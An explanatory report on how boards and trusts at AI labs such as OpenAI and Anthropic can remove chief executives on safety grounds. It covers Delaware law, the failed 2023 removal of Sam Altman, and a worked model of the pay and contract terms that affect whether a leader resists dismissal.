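# Designing the pay and control terms of AI lab leaders so that they do not resist removal on safety grounds

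## What it means to remove the head of an AI lab

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive, and boards mostly use that power when results are poor. At AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the power is also meant to protect safety. Leaders of these labs say that their technology could do enormous harm, and two of the largest labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given bodies with a public mission the right to choose directors. A safety-motivated removal happens when the body entitled to dismiss or sideline a lab's leader does so because it judges that the leader's conduct makes the lab's AI unsafe.

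The legal power to remove a leader does not guarantee that the removal lasts. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The outcome of such a dispute depends partly on the company's charter, which sets who votes on what, and the leader's employment contract, which sets what the leader gains or loses by leaving. Both are usually signed long before the dispute begins.

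### Who can dismiss whom

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the company or directs the people who do, and it normally chooses the officers, including the chief executive. Shareholders can remove directors by majority vote, but they cannot ordinarily dismiss a chief executive themselves.

*Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Stark and Giovannelli, 2018) describes how Philippe Buhannic, the founder of the software company TradingScreen, and a relative signed a shareholders' consent that purported to replace the chief executive, Pierre Schroeder. The Delaware Court of Chancery held the consent ineffective because only the board could hire and fire officers. TradingScreen's bylaws let the board remove an officer at any time but preserved the officer's contract rights,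 so an officer could lose the job immediately and still be owed the money the contract promised.

Directors cannot remove each other, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A dismissed chief executive who also sits on the board therefore keeps that seat until shareholders act.

Some founders hold shares with extra votes. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI division, ordinary shares carry one vote and insiders' Class B shares carry ten. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 85%. A founder in that position chooses the directors, so the board has little practical power to dismiss the founder.

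A public benefit corporation, the form that both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company take, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty changes the reasons on which a board may act, but not who can dismiss the chief executive. When an ordinary company is up for sale, its directors may have to pursue only the highest price, but directors of a public benefit corporation must still balance all three, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. A board that dismissed a commercially successful leader over safety would have similar latitude. Under the Delaware Code, its balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could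 approve it.

The public cannot sue to make the board strike that balance. Only shareholders can, and they need to hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave Anthropic's expected valuation at listing as $1.5 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion. Listing therefore greatly increases the number of shareholders who can sue, including investors angry that the board dismissed someone who was making them rich.

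When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it argued that the public benefit form lets directors weigh the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to shareholders. It created the trust, an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to address this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, while the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders cannot use those votes to remove the trust's directors without cause, because in Delaware only the class of shares that elects a director can do that. OpenAI is instead controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the commercial company's directors,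 and it can remove them. Both the trust and the foundation exercise their power over the chief executive through the directors they choose.

### Dismissal, replacement and sidelining

People who write about boardroom fights often run together three events that need different votes and leave the leader in different positions.

The simplest form of removal is for the board to vote to dismiss the leader. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a seven-seat board like Anthropic's, three votes at a meeting of four could in principle be enough, unless the charter or bylaws require more.

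If the directors side with the leader, whoever elects them has to replace them and then wait for the new ones to act, which takes longer and warns the leader. At Anthropic, if the trust wants to remove one specially designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

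When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the commercial board, so most of them would have been voting on their own seats if the foundation had tried to replace that board. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the plan, warned that the power to replace directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people holding it were loyal mainly to the company. Two-thirds of OpenAI's shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and they might help a leader by removing the directors who worry most about safety.

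Sidelining a leader means taking away some of their authority but leaving their title. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman or a designated alternative ordinarily makes the final decision on whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release. But the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. A regulator or a court could impose a similar limit. An overruled leader keeps their salary, shares and position, and so has less reason to resist. They also keep control of nearly everything else, including what information reaches the committee.

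Outside pressure can restore a leader as well as restrain one. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the company's board took Huang back days after rejecting his offer to return, and that President Trump claimed credit. Huang's departure had nothing to do with AI safety, but it is a recent example of a board reversing its decision on who should lead after someone with no vote intervened.

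### How leaders resist

Resistance is anything a leader does to prevent, reverse or deter removal. In rough order of time, a leader can try:

1. Rewriting the rules in advance. Musk can lose his posts at SpaceX only "by the vote of Class B holders", as Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* reports, and he controls those votes.
2. Withholding information from the board, so that directors never see the grounds for acting.
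3. Contesting the vote, by disputing who was entitled to cast it or by gathering enough votes to overturn it.
4. Threatening to leave with the staff, who may be harder to replace than the leader.
5. Rallying investors, who can press the directors directly or hold back money.
6. Suing, either to have a court declare the removal invalid or to collect on the contract.

Rule changes and withheld information are the hardest of these to study, because nobody counts the removals that a board never attempted. Delaware law makes the information problem a little worse. It protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director who believes a reassuring safety briefing runs little legal risk by not investigating further. OpenAI's board said it removed Altman in 2023 because he was "not consistently candid" with directors, which hindered them in doing their job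 (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

Employees can also react to a removal long before a court can settle much of the dispute. The TradingScreen suit began in 2017, and the court issued an order in January 2018. By the third day after the dismissal at OpenAI, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft.

Some resistance to removal is legitimate. Schroeder went to court to keep his job at TradingScreen, and he was right that the people trying to remove him had no power to do so. A contract that paid leaders to give up every challenge to their removal would also stop valid challenges like his.

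### The terms in a leader's contract

How hard leaders fight removal depends partly on how much money they would lose by leaving. In a hypothetical contract, a lab hires a chief executive at $1 million a year and grants her 480,000 shares, worth $50 each, that vest (become hers if she stays in the job) in 48 equal monthly parts. After 18 months, she has earned 180,000 shares ($9 million), and the other 300,000 ($15 million) have yet to vest.

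The contract also promises severance, which is money paid because the employment ends. She gets two years' salary if the board dismisses her without cause. Cause is misconduct listed in the contract, here fraud, a felony conviction or wilful breach of duty, for which the employer can dismiss her without severance. She also has a golden parachute, a payment promised if the company changes hands. Hers is acceleration, which gives her all her unvested shares at once. Acceleration is single-trigger if the sale alone sets it off and double-trigger if she must also lose her job.

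| What happens after 18 months | Severance | The 300,000 unvested shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She resigns | None | Lost |
| The board dismisses her for cause | None | Lost |
| The board dismisses her without cause | $2 million | Lost |
| The company is sold and she stays, single trigger | None | Hers at once |
| The company is sold and she stays, double trigger | None | Keep vesting monthly |
| The company is sold and the buyer dismisses her without cause, double trigger | $2 million | Hers at once |

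A board that dismissed her over safety would probably be dismissing her without cause, because the listed grounds for cause do not include taking risks that the directors think excessive. She would collect $2 million, forfeit $15 million, and lose whatever she valued about running the lab. Whether she leaves quietly depends on how those terms compare with what fighting is worth to her. This comparison can be written as an inequality, called the acceptance condition.

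She is not entrenched, though, because her board can dismiss her whenever it is willing to pay $2 million. Entrenchment means protection from removal regardless of performance. Musk's votes at SpaceX are a nearly pure example. Severance could also entrench a leader if it were so large that directors hesitated to pay it.

"Cause" has a separate meaning for directors. When a board is staggered, meaning only some of its seats come up for election each year, Delaware law by default lets shareholders remove a director only for cause. Stark and Giovannelli note that the director must then have notice and a chance to contest the charges. KSL reports that Anthropic's board will become staggered once most of its co-founders have left and their special voting stock no longer exists. Unless the charter provides otherwise, anyone trying to replace directors after that would have to bring and defend charges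 against them.

### Why safety is a harder ground than poor results

When a board dismisses a leader for poor results, shareholders have already seen the losses and have often been asking for a change. A board acting on safety grounds may have neither visible damage to point to nor shareholder support, because the harm may not have happened yet. The directors are relying on a forecast, and if they act in time to prevent the harm, the dismissed leader can say there was never any danger.

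A board may also be unable to show its evidence. The evidence could be a security weakness, the abilities of an unreleased model or complaints that employees made in confidence, and publishing any of these might do harm. Staff and investors then have to take the board's word against that of a leader they know. When OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023, they publicly cited a lack of candour but gave little detail. An independent review later found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts. This is the best-known dismissal at an AI lab, and it is still good evidence of how staff and investors respond when a board removes a popular leader and explains little. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a specific and credible safety warning.

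A lab may be growing very fast, perhaps because of the same haste that worries its board, which gives everyone who holds shares a financial reason to keep its leader. The shareholders can include the body with the power to remove the leader. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a dismissal that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to further shares, that pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed. Anthropic's trust would lose no money if Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, because the trust's special stock carries no economic rights.

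## How OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman failed in 2023

In June 2023, Sam Altman said at a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI's board could fire him and that he thought this was important. The board fired him on 17 November. By the night of 21 November, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

Much of the evidence about those five days comes from private texts, a sworn deposition and courtroom testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and now runs a competing AI business. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

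### How the board got its majority

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that November, including Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. The other four all voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a technology research centre at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were independent directors who held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the decision, so they would not lose money on shares if the company's value fell.

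According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Removal was not feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. They lost their majority when several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons.

The new majority was fragile. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. Without Toner, the vote for removal would have been three to two at best, and one new director friendly to Altman could have produced a tie. A charter can make it harder for a chief executive to shift the board's majority in this way by letting only non-executives choose the independent directors.

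The four directors worked in secret. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Secrecy weakened the board's case. Most of the screenshots in Ilya Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he testified that it had not occurred to him to check her accounts with the people she described. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But every extra interview would have raised the chance that Altman heard about the plan. A charter could have eased this problem by letting the independent directors suspend a chief executive on full pay while outside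 lawyers investigated. Altman could still have rallied the staff during a suspension, but the directors would have had to defend only an inquiry rather than a dismissal.

### Friday: a dismissal with little explanation

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. The board immediately announced his removal publicly, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

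The board took the chairmanship away from Brockman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned that day, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend about a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees promising to resign.

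The early pressure came mostly from loyalty to Altman and from public opinion, and the board had told people very little that could counter Altman's account. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A charter could require the board to state its grounds in writing, and have outside lawyers check them, before dismissing anyone. An employment contract could also make severance depend on the executive not recruiting colleagues for some months. But Altman held no equity in OpenAI, so the board had no unvested shares to bargain with.

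The directors also lacked adequate legal protection. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner later accused a company lawyer of trying to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. Company lawyers usually work with the executives every day, which is awkward for directors removing an executive. A charter can give independent directors their own lawyers and promise to cover their costs if someone sues them.

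### The weekend: Microsoft offers jobs

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the subsidiary could "support Sam in whatever way is needed". On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

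Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the unvested equity they would leave behind. That averages about $32 million for each of roughly 770 employees. Unvested shares normally discourage people from leaving a company, but Microsoft was preparing to replace them for everyone at once, so nobody would have had to quit alone.

Nadella offered to bring Altman into Microsoft for defensive reasons. He testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to go to Microsoft's competitors. But his offer also gave OpenAI's other investors a strong reason to want Altman back. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital had put hundreds of millions of dollars into OpenAI, and their stakes might become worthless. Fortune (2023) noted that the three firms could not fund Altman's next venture if it was part of Microsoft.

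Microsoft had this influence even though it had no seat on the board and, as one of its executives testified, "zero voting rights". The partnership agreement could have blocked the offer if it had barred Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff. But Microsoft would have wanted something in return for agreeing to that, and Google could still have made its own offer.

The directors also spent the weekend looking for allies. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. A merger was one of the board's few ways to keep the company going without Altman, but Microsoft might have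 been able to block it anyway. Although Microsoft had no say over who ran OpenAI, its first investment came with approval rights over major decisions, including mergers, according to an internal OpenAI memo from 2019.

### Monday: the staff letter and the share sale

An open letter to the board began circulating among employees on Monday 20 November. Published signature counts differ mainly because the number kept rising. Fortune reported more than 500 out of about 700 employees, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770 (97%) by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

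The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and they asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd (Fan and Nguyen). Murati signed, although the board had chosen her to replace Altman three days earlier. So did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Of the directors, only D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still resisted the demands.

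The letter also cited a remark made after OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that it would be consistent. That is a defensible reading of the duties of a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

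Many employees were about to turn some of those savings into cash by selling shares to investors led by Thrive, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). The company's previous valuation, in April, was $29 billion (GZERO Media, *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*). If the share price rose in proportion, stock worth $1 million in April would be worth nearly $3 million at the sale price. During the crisis, investors reportedly considered writing the shares down to nothing.

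Altman's return revived the sale. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reported that investors again planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. Gulf News later reported that the dismissal had delayed the deal into 2024.

Employees never had to choose between Altman and their money, so it is hard to tell how much of their support for him was financial. Signing the letter helped a leader whom many of them admired, and it was also the most likely way to save the share sale. Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the letter. Anyone who hesitated until Monday evening would have been refusing to join almost all of their colleagues. Because the board gave in, nobody had to carry out the threat to leave, and Altman told staff on his return, in a message OpenAI published, that the company had not lost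 a single employee. The letter is very good evidence that staff would make the threat together, but weaker evidence of how many would have left.

Dismissing Altman would not have endangered the employees' payout from the share sale if the buyers had already committed to complete the purchase whoever ran OpenAI. The buyers would probably have wanted a lower price for taking on that risk. The board could also have waited for the sale to close, which people expected to happen as soon as December. Employees would still have owned their unsold shares, but they would already have had some of the money.

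### Tuesday: the directors negotiate their own departure

No outsider could vote out OpenAI's directors. Nonprofits have no owners, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, explained to the jury. So staff and investors had to persuade the directors to resign, and the directors could bargain over their successors.

Altman took part in that bargaining. He texted Nadella and Scott to ask whether particular candidates would be acceptable. Nadella turned one down with a "No", and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. According to GeekWire, he added that the board could have ignored him. The board was legally free to do so, but it had good reason to consider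 Microsoft's objections because Microsoft was offering jobs to OpenAI's whole staff.

The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Smith had warned Altman that appointing Summers would let him decide Altman's future and called it "too risky", but Altman replied that he would accept it. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

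Altman had correctly said in June that the board could fire him, and it did so without asking anyone's permission. Keeping him out was harder because it also required staff and money, which the directors did not control.

Some charter terms would have strengthened the directors' position on Tuesday. A charter could bar a dismissed executive from helping to choose directors, have an outside body fill empty board seats, or require a waiting period before the company rehires anyone the board has dismissed. But none of these terms would have kept 747 employees from moving to Microsoft. If the directors had been unable to rehire Altman for 90 days, they might have had full legal control of a company with almost no staff.

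### How far safety was the reason

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, gave the clearest denial that safety was the reason for it. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the decision arose from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

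OpenAI released only this summary. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Still, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale separated distrust of Altman from concern about safety, and the two overlap.

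Toner agrees with part of the review. According to Fortune (2024), she denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, and blamed Altman for years of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying. PYMNTS lists her examples. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them about his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund. The only example directly about safety was her claim that he had on multiple occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

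McCauley put more weight on safety. She testified that the board doubted what Altman told it and worried about his resistance to oversight, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". One of the board's red flags was the deployment of GPT-4 in India, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of better-than-human AI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

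The most specific safety allegation concerns OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's memo contained a similar story about GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had never spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported.

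Schizer argued that no board could accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest. He has also defended the launch of ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology. He said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

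These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The review and Toner both reject the popular theory that the directors had seen something alarming in the lab. Toner and McCauley thought that they could not oversee the company because they could not believe its chief executive, and that this would become more dangerous as the models improved. Safety was therefore one reason Altman's honesty mattered so much to them, but there is little evidence that they thought his conduct was making the AI unsafe. The former directors' later testimony also calls for some caution, because they gave it in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

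### What one case can show

The removal failed even though three of the four directors behind it had no financial stake in OpenAI. But one case does not show how often such removals fail. Removals that the chief executive accepts quietly get far less attention, and no lawsuit makes the directors' texts public.

It is also unclear from this case which pressure decided the outcome. Microsoft's offer, the staff letter, the threat to the share sale and the investors' lobbying all came within about three days, and each strengthened the others. Sutskever's change of mind may point to the staff letter, since he said he reversed himself to save the company, and OpenAI could not survive without its staff. But he was only one of the four directors who removed Altman. He also owned a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, although he testified that he had not worried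 about losing his equity.

The case offers very little evidence on whether money can persuade a leader to go, because Altman had no OpenAI shares for a contract to protect or take away. It was also unusual that OpenAI had a partner able and willing to hire all its employees, and that the share sale was perhaps a month from closing. Employees at a listed lab might not have a single large payout at risk, but they could see the value of their shares fall within minutes of the announcement.

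## What a leader weighs when asked to go

Altman bargained to get his old job back in 2023 even though Microsoft was offering him a well-funded new lab. He evidently valued what he could gain by fighting more than a comfortable exit. The acceptance condition expresses this comparison as an inequality, which a lab can use to estimate how much it would have to pay a leader to leave quietly and what it could change instead of paying.

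### The acceptance condition

Suppose a board asks its chief executive to resign. If she agrees, she gets a severance payment, S, plus whatever she expects from her next job or company, O.

If she fights, she wins with probability q. She then keeps W, the money that comes from staying, which includes her salary, her unvested shares and any future grants. She also keeps B, her private benefits of control, which are what she gains from being in charge beyond pay and shares, such as power, status and influence over the mission. If she loses, with probability 1 − q, she is left with L, which covers her prospects after a public defeat and anything the company still owes her. Win or lose, the fight takes c from her in legal fees, time and reputation.

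Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the value of fighting, and she goes quietly when leaving is worth at least as much:

S + O ≥ q(W + B) + (1 − q)L − c

The condition leaves out shares that have already vested, because she normally keeps them whatever happens. It also assumes that she values a 50% chance of $200 million the same as a certain $100 million. Most people would prefer the certain money, so they would be somewhat cheaper to persuade than the formula implies.

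### A worked example

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real leader. In millions of dollars, let W = 500, B = 300, L = 100, c = 20 and O = 100. If the leader has even odds of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 430 to her. Her outside prospects are worth 100, so the payment has to cover the remaining 330.

| Chance that resistance succeeds (q) | Private benefits (B) | Value of fighting | Smallest payment she accepts (S) |
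| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 300 | 430 | 330 |
| 10% | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,780 | 1,680 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 420 | 320 |

If a leader values being in charge at $300 million (B = 300), each percentage point added to q, her chance of winning a fight to stay, raises the price of a quiet exit by $7 million. If B is 3,000, each point adds $34 million, and she would want $320 million to leave quietly even with only a 10% chance of winning.

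The chance of success matters so much because it multiplies both the money and the private benefits. With the values in the first row of the table, halving q lowers the necessary payment by $175 million, halving W lowers it by $125 million, and halving B lowers it by $75 million. Doubling the cost of the fight lowers it by only $20 million.

Lowering a leader's chance of success can therefore be cheaper than paying her. Cutting q from 50% to 10% saves $280 million in the example, or $1.36 billion if B is 3,000. OpenAI's directors lacked their own lawyers and a carefully checked statement of their grounds, and a lab could probably provide both for a few million dollars. How far these would lower q is a guess, but even a one-point drop would save $7 million, enough to cover that cost.

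This works less well when the leader already controls the votes. If q is close to 100%, the payment in the example rises to $680 million, and the lab cannot lower q without the leader's consent. Anthropic is an intermediate case because its founders cannot simply vote out the trust's directors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

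A lab should want q to be low for a leader whom the board has validly removed, but not for every leader, because some challenges are valid, as Schroeder's was at TradingScreen. A quick ruling from a neutral body would help with this more than rules that make every challenge hopeless.

### Whose estimate of the odds counts

The leader decides by her own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Suppose the directors think she has a 10% chance and offer her $100 million, twice the amount in the table. If she thinks her chance is 50%, she wants $330 million and fights. Chief executives tend to be confident, and Altman's return within five days has probably made other lab leaders more so. Because the leader acts on her own estimate, terms she has read and signed in advance have an advantage over measures the board keeps to itself, which can help the board win a fight but cannot persuade her to avoid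 one.

The odds can also change during the dispute. Microsoft's offer to Altman had two opposing effects. Suppose, in the example, that a rival offers the leader a job worth an extra $200 million to her, whether she leaves quietly or fights and loses. O and L both rise to 300, and the payment she needs falls from $330 million to $230 million because she now has a good job to go to. But if the rival also offers to hire her staff, raising q from 50% to 80%, the payment she needs rises to $380 million. A board's offer that was enough to secure a quiet exit could therefore become too low within days.

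### When fighting should cost the leader the payment

The table assumes that a leader who fights gives up S. But companies often owe ordinary severance after any dismissal without cause, even if the leader fights and loses. Because the leader collects the payment both by leaving and by fighting and losing, most of its effect cancels out. With the inputs from the first two rows, the payment needed to make leaving the better choice rises from $330 million to $660 million when q is 50%, and from $50 million to $500 million when q is 10%.

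A modest payment that a leader receives only if she leaves without fighting can do more to prevent a fight than a huge one she receives whether or not she fights. The difference is largest when she would probably lose, because she would then almost certainly get the unconditional payment even if she fought. The contract has to define "fighting" narrowly, though, or she could lose her payment for asking a court whether the vote was valid.

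### What Anthropic's founders have at stake

Anthropic's stock market listing makes it possible to put a figure on part of W. In February 2026, the company gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, about 2.4 million restricted stock units each, followed by another 537,000 each in July (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). Each unit becomes a share when it vests, and the units vest quarterly over several years if the holder still works at Anthropic. The company discloses these grants only for the Amodeis, but Gerut infers from the other five co-founders' matching holdings that they received the same.

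Assuming the company was worth $2 trillion, Gerut valued the 2026 grants at about $505 million per person, including about 1.4 million options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). But Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold shares at $83 each, which makes the 2.94 million units worth $244 million.

Some of this is no longer at risk, because each founder had 639,500 units due to vest by late November. If those came from the 2026 grants, about 2.3 million remain, worth $191 million at the offering price. The February options could add as much as $116 million, before subtracting the cost of exercising them, or nothing if they are among the 2.2 million options that each founder can already exercise. Amodei would therefore forfeit between about $190 million and $310 million by leaving, plus any part of his 2025 awards that has yet to vest. His salary of $1.4 million a year is small by comparison.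 The illustrative W of $500 million is rather high for him, though a few more years of similar grants would close the gap.

He already owns far more than that. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each founder, roughly 1.4% of the company. *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that each then sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Seven times that share count equals the total Anthropic gives for shares sold by existing holders.

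| Date and share price | Amodei's remaining unvested units (about 2.3 million) | His other holdings (about 237 million shares and options) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering, $83 | $191 million | $19.7 billion |
| 19 November close, about $97 | $223 million | $23.0 billion |
| 24 November close, $81.91 | $188 million | $19.4 billion |
| 27 November, about $90 | $207 million | $21.4 billion |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day close, and Novaknown gives the price on 24 November. The last price is from a filing with the SEC (2026), the US markets regulator, in which Anthropic's finance chief reported selling shares at about $90 to $92. The larger holdings include options at full value, which slightly overstates them.

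Between the first and second closing prices in the table, Amodei's other holdings lost about $3.6 billion, more than ten times what he would forfeit by leaving. Losing unvested stock is therefore a weak threat to a founder this rich. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the pay researcher Courtney Yu making a similar point about annual pay: founders "can just live off the wealth of the equity they already own". Amodei has also pledged to give away 80% of his shares, although *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) reports that he can change his mind.

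Vested shares drop out of the acceptance condition only if their price is the same whoever wins, and that assumption matters a lot when the stake is this large. If Amodei thought Anthropic would be worth 5% less without him, staying in charge would be worth nearly $1 billion to him through his shares alone. He would have some reason to think this, because Anthropic told investors that he and his sister would be "difficult to replace". But a public fight that lowered the price by 5% would cost him the same amount. He could not easily avoid that loss by selling first, because the founders' agreements restrict when they can sell (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*). For a founder with a large stake, c could be hundreds of millions of dollars rather than the 20 in the example. Whether the stake encourages him to resist depends mainly on whether he thinks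 investors would dislike his departure more than the fight.

### Evidence that personal stakes drive resistance

Most of the evidence comes from company takeovers, where the target company's chief executive usually loses the job and outsiders can see whether the managers resisted.

*Agency Theory, Managerial Welfare, and Takeover Bid Resistance* (Walkling and Long, 1984) studied cash tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. It found that whether managers opposed a bid was directly related to how the bid would change their own wealth. *How Managerial Wealth Affects the Tender Offer Process* (Cotter and Zenner, 1994) also found that the more managers stood to gain from an offer, the less likely they were to resist it and the more likely it was to succeed.

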